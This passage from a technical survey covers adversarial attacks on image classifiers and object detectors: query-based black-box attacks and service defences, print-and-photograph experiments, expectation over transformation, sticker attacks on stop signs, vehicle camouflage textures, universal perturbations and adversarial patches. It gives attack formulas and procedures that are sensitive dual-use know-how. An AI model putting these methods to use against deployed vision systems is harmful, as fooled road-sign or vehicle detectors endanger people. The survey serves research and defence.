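The first three rows can be compared directly only with each other, and so can the next three. Medians and means also measure different things. A mean of 117 queries, for example, could come from 95% of pictures needing one query and the rest needing 2,317. The median would then be one, even though a few attacks would take as long as before.

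Some images take many queries to attack with any method. Zheng and colleagues found that these images tend to lie far from the model's decision boundary. They also found that ConvNeXt and vision transformers generally took more queries per success than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. But white-box attacks succeeded on the newer networks too, so a model that takes more queries to attack doesn't necessarily have fewer adversarial examples.

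Suya's group criticise two other habits in published comparisons. Many papers test only untargeted attacks on undefended models, where nearly every method succeeds and the differences disappear. They also give each transfer attack the same number of steps, although some take much longer per step. When Suya's group gave the attacks equal time, one overtook a rival because it ran almost twice as fast. They recommend measuring success within a given time, which is closer to a real attacker's concerns.

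### What a service can do

The simplest defences make queries slow or expensive. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that a service may lock out a client who queries too often. At one query a second, the median label-only attack of 2018 would take 31 days, the median attack using full scores a little over three hours, and an attack with 117 queries about two minutes.

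Prices have a similar effect. In 2018, the company Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries to one of its image classifiers after the first 2,500. At that rate, 11,550 queries would cost about $22 and 2.7 million about $6,500. Limits on speed and spending therefore most hinder attackers who see little of the model's output and have no surrogate model.

In experiments by Ilyas's group, hiding the model's scores raised the median number of queries an attack needed more than 200-fold. Later label-only attacks have narrowed this gap. In BlackboxBench, targeted attacks using the random searches SignFlip and RayS succeeded on more than 70% of pictures with up to 100,000 queries, even against defended models.

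A service can also look for repeated similar queries. Boundary Attack and Square Attack send long runs of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. The service could store a compact fingerprint of each picture and flag an account that keeps sending close matches. Its designers have to choose the similarity threshold carefully, since people do upload several shots of the same scene. BlackboxBench doesn't test this kind of detection, so its rankings don't show which attacks would evade it. An attack that needs only a few queries produces few matches to detect, and a transferred example may need just one query.

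Zheng and colleagues did test three other types of defence:

- **Random noise.** RND adds a little noise to every incoming picture, which makes the answers less consistent. It mainly increased the number of queries and did not greatly reduce success.
- **Misleading scores.** AAA alters the scores so that a score-based attack moves in the wrong direction. It markedly reduced the success of these attacks, but it does nothing against attacks that use only labels.
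- **Adversarial training.** This greatly reduced success, while the successful attacks took about as many queries as before.

The success rate of MCG, the strongest attack in these tests, fell by only 10–15% against the defences. Like gradient masking, RND and AAA make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them, so an attacker who knows how these defences work may succeed more often than the attacks tested here.

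Defences that count or compare queries work only if the model's owner can see the queries. Some companies put the model on the customer's own device, inside encrypted hardware that hides its parameters. Suya's group point out that an attacker can then query it without limit.

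## What survives printing and photographing

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker gives the model a digital file. An attacker can't do this when the model's input comes from a camera. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether perturbations survive being photographed. They printed adversarial examples, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photographs through the network they had attacked.

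### The photograph experiment

The group ran white-box attacks on Inception v3. They used FGSM, the basic iterative method and the targeted version that pushes each picture towards its least likely class, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. The procedure was as follows:

1. Arrange pairs of unaltered and adversarial pictures on a page, with a QR code in each corner.
2. Print the page at 600 dots per inch on an office printer.
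3. Photograph it by hand with a Nexus 5x phone.
4. Run a program that finds the four QR codes, corrects the perspective and cuts out each picture.
5. Classify the cut-out pictures.

The group deliberately let the lighting, distance and angle vary, because small variations might destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. But they always worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. They discarded any photograph in which the program missed a QR code.

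The researchers tested each attack at each budget on two sets of 102 pictures. They chose the first set at random to estimate how often the attack works on an arbitrary picture. For the second, they kept only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, with at least 80% confidence. An attacker who has the model can make the same selection before printing anything.

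### The destruction rate

The group measured the damage done by printing and photographing with the destruction rate:

> d = Σ aₖ · bₖ · cₖ / Σ aₖ · bₖ

For picture k, a is 1 if the network labels the unaltered file correctly, b is 1 if it mislabels the adversarial file, and c is 1 if it labels the photograph of the adversarial picture correctly; each is 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the attacks that worked digitally, and the numerator counts how many of those failed once photographed.

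Suppose the network labels 80 of 102 unaltered pictures correctly, and the attack fools it on 60 of those 80. The destruction rate covers only those 60. If the network labels 15 of them correctly in the photographs, the rate is 15/60, or 25%.

The measure can overstate how often attacks survive. It counts a photograph as a surviving attack even if the network would have mislabelled it without the perturbation. It also counts a targeted example that receives a different wrong label from the one the attacker wanted.

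### The cheapest attack survived best

The table shows the destruction rates at a budget of 16/255, judged by the network's top label.

| Attack | Random pictures | Preselected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class method | 72.2% | 87.5% |

All the preselected examples fooled the network as digital files. After printing, about 95% of the FGSM examples still fooled it, compared with 40% and 12.5% for the two iterative methods. This is the opposite of the usual ranking for digital images, where the iterative methods do better than FGSM.

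Kurakin's group attributed the reversal to the subtle, interdependent pixel changes that iterative attacks make, which the printer and camera remove. The results for preselected pictures fit this explanation. Choosing examples that fooled the network with high confidence helped FGSM but made both iterative methods more fragile, which suggests that the iterative methods had reached high confidence through details that don't survive.

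Perturbation size may also explain part of the difference. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16 steps, while an iterative attack can move a value up and later back down, leaving it well inside the limit. FGSM therefore tends to make a larger L2 change at the same L∞ budget. The experiment didn't equalise L2 distance, so it can't separate the effect of subtlety from that of size. Size clearly matters, because about half of the preselected FGSM examples stopped working when the budget was only 2/255.

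In many of the surviving errors, the network also ranked the correct label near the top. It was back among the network's five best guesses in 39.4% of the preselected FGSM photographs at 16/255.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the set-up with a ResNet-50 network, a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. The network classified five of six unaltered pictures correctly, both as files and as photographs of prints. With either FGSM or a 12-step PGD attack at 8/255, it got none of the files right but three of the photographs. This confirms that printing weakens digital attacks. FGSM survived printing and photographing no better than PGD here, but six pictures are too few to contradict the earlier result.

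The 2016 experiment used one network, one printer and one phone, so its percentages may not apply to other equipment. The program used the QR codes to correct for the camera's tilt and align each picture almost exactly with the original file, which usually isn't possible with pictures from a camera in the street. Wiyatno and colleagues observe that printed examples of this kind seem to work only when viewed from the front and when light, distance and angle vary little.

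### Testing the distortions one at a time

Kurakin's group applied several of these changes in software to 1,000 pictures to find out which ones destroyed adversarial examples. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% of the examples made with the iterative methods. No change destroyed every example, and FGSM examples again survived most often.

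Changes in brightness and contrast do little harm to a perturbation because they treat all pixels alike. Brightening adds the same amount to every value, so the differences between neighbouring pixels remain. Blur replaces each value with an average of its surroundings. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 steps and lowers the next by 8, averaging the two cancels the change, but a patch of pixels that all rise by 8 keeps most of its change.

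The group also attacked a phone app, the TensorFlow Camera Demo, which labels whatever the phone is pointed at. The app recognised a printed picture of a washing machine as a "washer" but mislabelled two perturbed versions. The group had not used the app's network to compute the perturbations, so this was a black-box attack that relied on transfer. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but does not measure how often it succeeds.

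### What the printer and paper change

Printers can't reproduce every colour a file can contain. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera measured this loss in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median error was 14.4 on a standard colour-difference scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable. Average chroma, which measures how vivid a colour is, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. A perturbation that relies on the contrast between two vivid colours may therefore lose much of that contrast when printed.

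A limited range of colours doesn't necessarily weaken an attack if the attacker plans for it. Shrestha and colleagues compared two simulated decals. One used only printable colours they had measured, and the other used an evenly spaced set of colours that the printer could not fully reproduce. Across repeated runs, the printable decal was more effective against three of six networks that label every pixel of a scene, and less effective against some other models.

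Colour errors harm faint patterns more than strong ones. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulates printing errors by changing each colour value at random by up to a set percentage. With errors of up to 20%, the success rate fell from 89.4% to 83.3% for an unrestricted patch and from 74.2% to 27.3% for a patch limited to a brightness range of 0.24. Colours can also vary between prints, as *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports for commercial 3D printing, so a test of one copy may not predict how the next will perform.

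Paper narrows the range of brightness too, because white paper absorbs some light and black ink reflects some. If black appears as 30 in the photograph and white as 220, the original 255 steps shrink to 190, and a change of 16 steps becomes one of about 12. Glare from glossy paper can also hide part of the pattern.

Many printers can only place a dot of ink or leave a gap, so they imitate intermediate shades by varying the pattern of dots, a process called halftoning. *A binary noisy channel to model errors in printing process* (Gorbachev and Yakovleva, 2011) treats misprinted dots as noise on top of halftoning. If a printer with 600 dots per inch prints a 299-pixel picture two inches wide, each pixel covers about 4 × 4 dots. Changing a pixel's value by 16/255 then adds or removes about one of its 16 dots. A change of 8/255 amounts to half a dot, which the printer can reproduce only on average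 over several pixels.

*Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (Lo and Patel, 2021) tested simulated halftoning as a defence. The method rounds each colour value to 0 or 1 and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, which roughly preserves the average shade. On CIFAR-10, this raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under PGD from 0.01% to 9.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.0% to 88.6%. The attack took the halftoning into account, which helps explain the small gain. The simulation used one dot per pixel for each colour, which is coarser than a typical print.

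Adversarial patches can lose most of their effect when printed, even on an expensive printer. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used a professional machine that costs about $35,000 to print patches designed to hide five objects from two object detectors. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. Patches inserted digitally lowered it to 0.66, but the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90.

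The group found that 99.3% of the pixels differed between the digital and printed versions and attributed this to the printing process. But the camera alone changed an average of 78% of the pixels between photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the differences is better evidence that printing matters. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 221 steps between the digital and printed versions, compared with 75 between repeated photographs, although this measures only the most affected value.

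### What the camera changes

The lens blurs fine detail before light reaches the sensor, and poor focus or a moving hand blurs it further. Lenses differ in which spatial frequencies they weaken most, and so in which patterns they let through. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, used this difference to design pictures for a screen that fooled a classifier about 90% of the time through one lens but less than 10% of the time through another.

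The sensor then divides the image into a fixed grid of pixels. Shrestha's group give the example of a decal two metres wide, made of 256 × 256 coloured squares, which an overhead camera photographs at 5.6 centimetres per pixel. Each pixel spans about seven squares in each direction and records only their average colour, so a pattern that alternates from square to square disappears, however accurately the printer reproduced it. The sensor also adds random noise, which is partly why repeated photographs of the same scene differ.

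An image signal processor turns the sensor's raw data into a finished photograph. In most colour cameras, each pixel measures only red, green or blue, so the processor estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. It may also remove noise, sharpen edges and adjust brightness. Noise removal can suppress a faint perturbation, while sharpening can strengthen it. The attacker often can't calculate the result in advance because, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains, the processor's modules are proprietary and users don't know how they behave.

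Phan and colleagues isolated the effect of this processing by adding perturbations directly to raw camera data. A perturbation designed for one commercial processor, the ARM Mali C71, produced the intended wrong label 94.4% of the time. When the same altered data went through another, the Movidius Myriad 2, the classifier made an error only 34.3% of the time. Both tests used the same classifier, so an attack that works on one camera may fail on another that runs an identical model.

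Finally, the camera usually saves the picture as a JPEG file. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. If the step for a fine pattern is 16, a perturbation that raises its strength from 0 to 7 is rounded back to 0. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, so JPEG tends to preserve broad changes better than fine ones.

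### Faint patterns that survive

An invisible perturbation could still survive printing despite these distortions. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) trained one network to hide 100 bits of data in a picture and another to read them from a photograph of it. During training, they simulated tilt, blur, colour changes, noise and JPEG compression. In 1,890 photographs of prints and screens, covering 18 combinations of camera and printer or display, the second network read an average of 98.7% of the bits correctly. An attacker has a harder task, because the target network isn't trained to respond to the attacker's pattern, but the result shows that a camera can capture a faint pattern from a print.

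Xu and colleagues did something similar in an attack, printing the six pictures after each PGD step, photographing them and computing the loss from the photographs. They used the gradient at the photographed picture to adjust the digital file, as if the printer and camera had changed nothing. This works if brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. With a budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD left three of the six printed pictures correctly classified, but this version left none.

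## Optimising objects for many viewpoints and lighting conditions

The pictures that Kurakin's group printed fooled a network when photographed with a phone pointed roughly straight at the page. But a camera in a moving car captures a road sign from constantly changing distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that this movement makes adversarial signs almost harmless to self-driving cars.

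### The objection from moving cameras

Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. They perturbed 100 of the images with FGSM, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the pages from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the pages are much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on a road. The perturbation limit for FGSM was 51/255, more than six times the common 8/255.

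| Sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The iterative attack reduced detections from 65% to 29% at 0.5 metres but made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. Its pattern was finely detailed, and from further away each camera pixel averages over more of the print. The evidence at 1.5 metres is limited, though, because YOLO found only 28 of the 100 unaltered signs at that distance, and the destruction rates appear to be based on those 28.

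Distance doesn't always weaken an attack. The group also attacked a traffic-sign classifier, using 30 pictures, and the destruction rate for FGSM fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% (probably two pictures out of nine) at 1.5 metres. These perturbations were coarser, so the camera could still pick them up from further away. Each perturbation seems to work best at a particular distance.

The group then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In one run it labelled a perturbed sign a "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. A car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would ignore such an error. The evidence on angles was weaker because it came from one small laboratory test, in which YOLO labelled a perturbed sign a "toilet" from one angle at about 20 centimetres.

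All three attacks had optimised each perturbation for a single digital picture, so the experiments showed that ordinary perturbations are sensitive to viewing distance, but not that every perturbation must be. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could make examples that work under most viewing conditions.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary perturbations are fragile. He showed a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labelled "desktop computer" until he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, which moves the edge of a 299-pixel picture by about a third of a pixel. He then optimised a perturbation over many random enlargements at once, and it worked at all of them.

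Athalye and three colleagues developed this into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. If t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, the attacker chooses the altered picture x′ to

> maximise the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the target label. The second penalises visible changes, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. The attack measures these changes as distances in a colour space called LAB, where colours that are equally far apart look roughly equally different to people. It measures them after the transformation, so only changes that would appear in the camera's image count.

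Nobody can compute the average over every possible transformation, so the attack estimates it from samples:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current picture and run the results through the network.
3. Average the objective over the batch, and compute its gradient back through the network and the transformations.
4. Move the picture in the direction that raises the average, and clip any invalid values.
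5. Draw new transformations and repeat.

Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the objective by 3 in one view and lowers it by 3 in another, while brightening a second pixel raises it by 1 in both. An attack on the first view alone would rely mostly on the first pixel. EOT optimises the average over both views, and the average effect is 0 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so it uses only the second.

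Each sample needs one forward and one backward pass, so the total number of passes is twice the number of samples per step times the number of steps. With 40 samples per step, an attack of 1,000 steps takes 80,000 passes, compared with 2,000 for a single view. Athalye's group tried four values of λ for each 3D object, which would bring the total to 320,000, still fewer than the 400,000 passes that the Carlini and Wagner attack can use on one digital image. Rendering a 3D object from a new angle takes extra time, so the group reused up to 32 of the 40 views from one step to the next.

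The method worked well on flat pictures. The group assigned a random target label to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then tested each altered picture under 1,000 new transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and scaling by factors of 0.9 to 1.4. On average, Inception v3 returned the target label 96.4% of the time.

EOT offers no guarantee outside the range of transformations the attacker samples. A wider range usually requires a larger perturbation, and if the range is too wide, no perturbation works. EOT is also useful against defences that randomly transform the input, as described in a later section.

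### The turtle and the baseball

For solid objects, the group kept the shape fixed and optimised the texture, the colour pattern that covers the surface. Each transformation produced a view of the object from a random direction. In simulation, they tried 20 target labels on each of ten objects. The network returned the target label in 83.4% of views on average, but the standard deviation was 21.7 points, so the attack worked much less often on some objects.

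They then had two objects made by commercial colour 3D printing. To allow for inaccurate colours and uneven light, they also varied the brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3. The network recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The table shows the results for 100 photographs of each altered object.

| Object | Target label | Target | Another wrong label | Correct |
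|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. The turtle's second most common label was "revolver", for instance, and the network often labelled the baseball "coffee".

This result is better evidence against the objection about angles than the one about distance. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3 units from the object, so the furthest view was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. When a car approaches a sign from 75 metres to 7.5 metres, the distance shrinks by a factor of ten. The photographers also walked around the objects instead of choosing viewpoints at random. The attack was white-box and was carried out on a classifier rather than a detector.

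### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested road signs over much larger distances in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), also optimises for an average over many views, but most of its samples are real photographs of the sign. They argued that simulated transformations can miss subtle physical effects. They photographed the sign at different distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial changes such as random crops and shifts in brightness.

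With δ for the perturbation and M for a mask, the attacker solves

> minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target)

The mask is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere. It keeps the perturbation off the background, which an attacker can't control, and it can take the shape of graffiti, which people tend to ignore. To place the mask, the group first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in a few areas. They then put the mask over those areas and optimised again with an L2 penalty. The function Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in photograph i.

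NPS is the non-printability score, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had devised for adversarial eyeglass frames. For each colour p̂ in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours p, then adds up the results:

> NPS = Σ over p̂ of [ Π over p of |p̂ − p| ]

If a colour is printable, one of the distances is zero, so the product is too. Suppose a printer could produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A grey of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0, while a grey of 0.7 would score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Minimising the score therefore moves each colour towards one that the printer can reproduce.

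The group trained two sign classifiers as targets for its attacks. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, with American stop signs in place of German ones, with 95.7% accuracy. The attacks aimed to make LISA-CNN classify a stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign, and GTSRB-CNN classify it as an 80 speed limit sign.

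In the stationary test, the group photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. They then classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier recognised the unaltered sign under the same conditions.

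| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed to fool the classifier from five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, but worked from every position further away. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN assigned the sign with black and white stickers a probability of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop".

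The main limits of the experiment concern the two classifiers it attacked, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Both were research classifiers that the group had built, and the attack had full access to them. They classified only the sign, which the group cut out of each picture by hand. When the group cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the black and white stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

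The method also worked on Inception v3, a standard network. With stickers on the objects, the network labelled a microwave "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug "cash machine" in 10 of 14.

### The dispute over cropping

Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos from Eykholt's group. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

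They attributed the difference to cropping. Accurately cropping a sign and resizing it to the 32 × 32 pixels the classifiers required makes a sign 10 feet away look almost the same as one 40 feet away. Cropping also removes much of the effect of viewing angle. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are often slightly off, so the pattern's position in the box varies. It also processes more pixels and more of the surroundings.

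This was a valid criticism of the claim that the stickers keep working at different distances. But the stickers were designed to fool other networks, so the test measured how well they transfer to detectors and could not show that detectors resist attacks designed to fool them.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) settled that question two months later in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They constructed patterns, including some on physical objects, that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the perturbations had to be large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP2 to detectors. Its hiding attack made them miss a real stop sign, and its appearing attack used stickers to make them detect a sign that wasn't there. *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted EOT to attack Faster R-CNN. A person would probably notice that its altered signs looked unusual, but would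 still recognise them as stop signs.

Adversarial signs needed large, visible changes, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes far less effort and expertise. Cars already have to cope with missing signs, because wind blows signs down and some junctions never had one. An adversarial sign therefore matters most if it does something a missing sign can't, such as pass unnoticed by people or produce a particular wrong label. Later tests on real cars examined how such signs affect a whole driving system.

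### Gradients through a renderer

RP2 works for flat signs because stretching and tilting a flat pattern is enough to match it to a photograph. On a car or a turtle, different parts of the texture come into view as the camera moves, so the attack needs a renderer, a program that draws a 3D model as a picture. The attack must also calculate how each texture value affects each pixel.

For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* writes the rendered picture as

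> picture = M · x + b

where x is now the texture, b is the background, and M is a table of weights (not the mask used in RP2). If a pixel takes 0.7 of its value from texture point A and 0.3 from point B, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness in that pixel, the pixel contributes 1.4 to the gradient for A and 0.6 to the gradient for B. Adding up the contributions from all the pixels gives the gradient for the whole texture. The renderer has to calculate M and b again for every new pose.

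An ordinary renderer also assigns a pixel at the edge of a car to either the car or the road, and treats a surface as either visible or hidden. Gradients can't be computed reliably at these abrupt changes. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a differentiable renderer that makes the changes gradual by treating surfaces near an edge as partly transparent and blending neighbouring texture points. The renderer also models direct sunlight and light reflected from the surroundings. When the group ran several older attacks with this renderer, the success rates rose, which suggests that realistic lighting accounts for part of an attack's strength.

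### Gradients past the printer and camera

A renderer can only approximate a real printer and camera. The attack by Xu and colleagues described in the previous section instead computes its loss from photographs of real prints. If d stands for everything that printing and photographing do to a picture, the attack writes the photograph as

> d(x + δ) = (x + δ) + C

where C is the difference between the photograph and the file. The gradient calculation treats C as a constant, so the gradient passes straight through the printer and camera to the file. This is called a straight-through estimator. If a value is 0.60 in the file and 0.48 in the photograph, C is −0.12. The network sees 0.48, and if the loss rises with brightness there, the attack raises the 0.60.

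The approximation helped single-step attacks too. At a budget of 16/255, ordinary FGSM left two of the six printed pictures correctly classified, while FGSM with a straight-through gradient left none. At 2/255, even the 12-step PGD version left two of the six correctly classified. Small errors in cropping the photographs may have weakened the attack, because the method relies on each pixel in the photograph matching the same pixel in the file.

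Paper and labour limit this method more than computing power does. The group made 113 printouts, and each 12-step PGD run needed 13 of them, including one for the random start. They left combining the method with EOT for later work. Combining them directly, with 40 viewpoints, would require 40 photographs per step, or 480 for 12 steps.

Xu and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to attack objects in a scene without printing anything. They placed a rectangular picture in 20 street scenes to try to confuse a Faster R-CNN detector of vehicles and pedestrians. They computed the loss from the simulator's image, which included all its lighting effects, but passed the gradient through a much simpler renderer that only fitted the flat picture into the right place. The table gives the detector's average precision (AP50), which falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A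 detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Change to the picture | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Up to 2/255 | 33.2% |
| Up to 4/255 | 17.1% |
| Up to 8/255 | 4.2% |
| Unlimited | 0.0% |
| Unlimited, without the straight-through gradient | 38.7% |

A change of at most 2/255 with the straight-through gradient harmed detection more than an unlimited change without it. At 8/255, false detections against the background rose from 15 to 110 and missed objects from 306 to 436. Faint perturbations can therefore survive a complicated renderer, but real printing and weather might still remove them. The detector was already weak, missing 303 objects without any picture in the scene.

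### Transfer to other models, vehicles and scenes

An attacker rarely knows which detector a camera uses. In their 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues designed a camouflage texture for a whole vehicle and tested it on detectors they had not used to make it. They generated views in the CARLA driving simulator at 60 locations for training and 20 others for testing, under four kinds of lighting, at distances from 5 to 40 metres, and with cameras all around and above the vehicle.

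They optimised the texture against four surrogate detectors at once. To choose them, they computed the cosine similarity between each pair of detectors' gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, and picked the detectors whose gradients differed most. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related, made a poor pair because they contributed nearly the same information. Going from two surrogates to four improved transfer, but a fifth added very little.

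The attack lowers the detectors' confidence in the vehicle, flattens the features inside the networks and penalises sharp colour changes between neighbouring texture points. Removing the term for internal features reduced success on other detectors by 13 to 15 percentage points, and removing the colour penalty reduced it by about 14. The latter result fits the earlier evidence that cameras preserve coarse patterns better than fine ones.

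The group also made a physical version by covering a 1:18 scale model car with printed film. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the vehicle was below 50%.

| Detectors | Simulator | Scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The attack succeeded more often on the other detectors than on the surrogates, probably because the selection of surrogates had favoured unusual networks that are hard to fool together. The drop of 9 to 11 points from simulator to scale model is small, but it could be larger for a full-sized car, which is much harder to cover and photograph.

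The evidence that the texture works on other vehicles is weaker. The group put the texture optimised for an SUV on a sports car and a minibus without optimising it again. It still worked in the examples they show, but they give no success rates.

The textures transferred poorly to tasks they had not been optimised for. One made for two detectors reduced the accuracy of KNet, a network that labels every pixel, from 83.8% to only 71.4%. When the group replaced one of the detectors with KNet during optimisation, KNet's accuracy fell to 37.9%. The texture was then slightly less effective against the remaining detector, Swin-T, whose average precision was 46.6% instead of 41.5%. The group found a similar trade-off with a network that estimates distances.

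Using several surrogates makes each step slower. Their gradients also conflict, so the group divided the texture into small squares and reconciled the gradients separately in each one. With squares of 16 × 16 points, a step took 1.89 seconds instead of 1.27, and success on the surrogates rose from 62.9% to 76.8%. With squares of 8 × 8 points, a step took 5.23 seconds and the results did not improve. At 1.89 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take just over five hours, and the attacker could then use the texture against any number of cameras without further computation.

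## Patches, eyeglasses and clothing

Some adversarial patterns can be reused more widely than a vehicle's camouflage texture because they cause errors on pictures of different things. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that the same faint pattern changes a network's label for most photographs it is added to.

### One perturbation for many pictures

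With C(x) for the network's label, the attacker looks for one perturbation v such that

> ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for most pictures x.

The algorithm builds v gradually from a set of training pictures:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next picture x. If adding v already changes its label, move on to another picture.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes x + v across a boundary, and add that change to v.
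4. If v is now larger than ε, project it back within the budget.
5. Go through the set again until v changes the labels of the desired share of pictures.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with an L∞ budget of 10/255, then tested the resulting perturbations on 50,000 others. They changed from 77.8% of the labels for the VGG-19 network to 93.7% for VGG-F, including labels that were wrong to begin with. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per ImageNet class, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) puts the number of pictures needed to change half of them at about 2,000.

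Once the attacker has computed the universal perturbation v, attacking a new picture takes one addition and no passes through the network. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per picture on GoogLeNet, so attacking 50,000 pictures separately would take about 11 hours. At the same speed, one pass of the universal algorithm over 10,000 pictures would take at most 2.2 hours, and later passes need DeepFool only for the pictures that v doesn't yet fool. The attacker may not need access to the target network, since the perturbation made for VGG-19 changed 53.6% to 73.5% of the labels that five other networks assigned.

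The disadvantage is that the perturbation is larger. In the L2 version, its norm was about 4% of an average picture's, roughly 20 times the average norm of the perturbations DeepFool computed for individual pictures.

Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. The group trained VGG-F for five more epochs on pictures altered with ten such perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation still changed 76.2% of the labels.

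### The adversarial patch

A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, which is impractical for someone who can only place objects in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, kept the idea of one reusable pattern but confined it to a small area, where it can replace the picture completely. The attacker chooses a patch p to

> maximise the average over x, t and l of log P(target | A(p, x, t, l))

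Here A rotates and scales the patch according to t and pastes it into picture x at position l. The method is expectation over transformation, with random backgrounds and positions as well as random views. Pixels under the patch may change by any amount, so the size of the patch limits the attack instead of ε.

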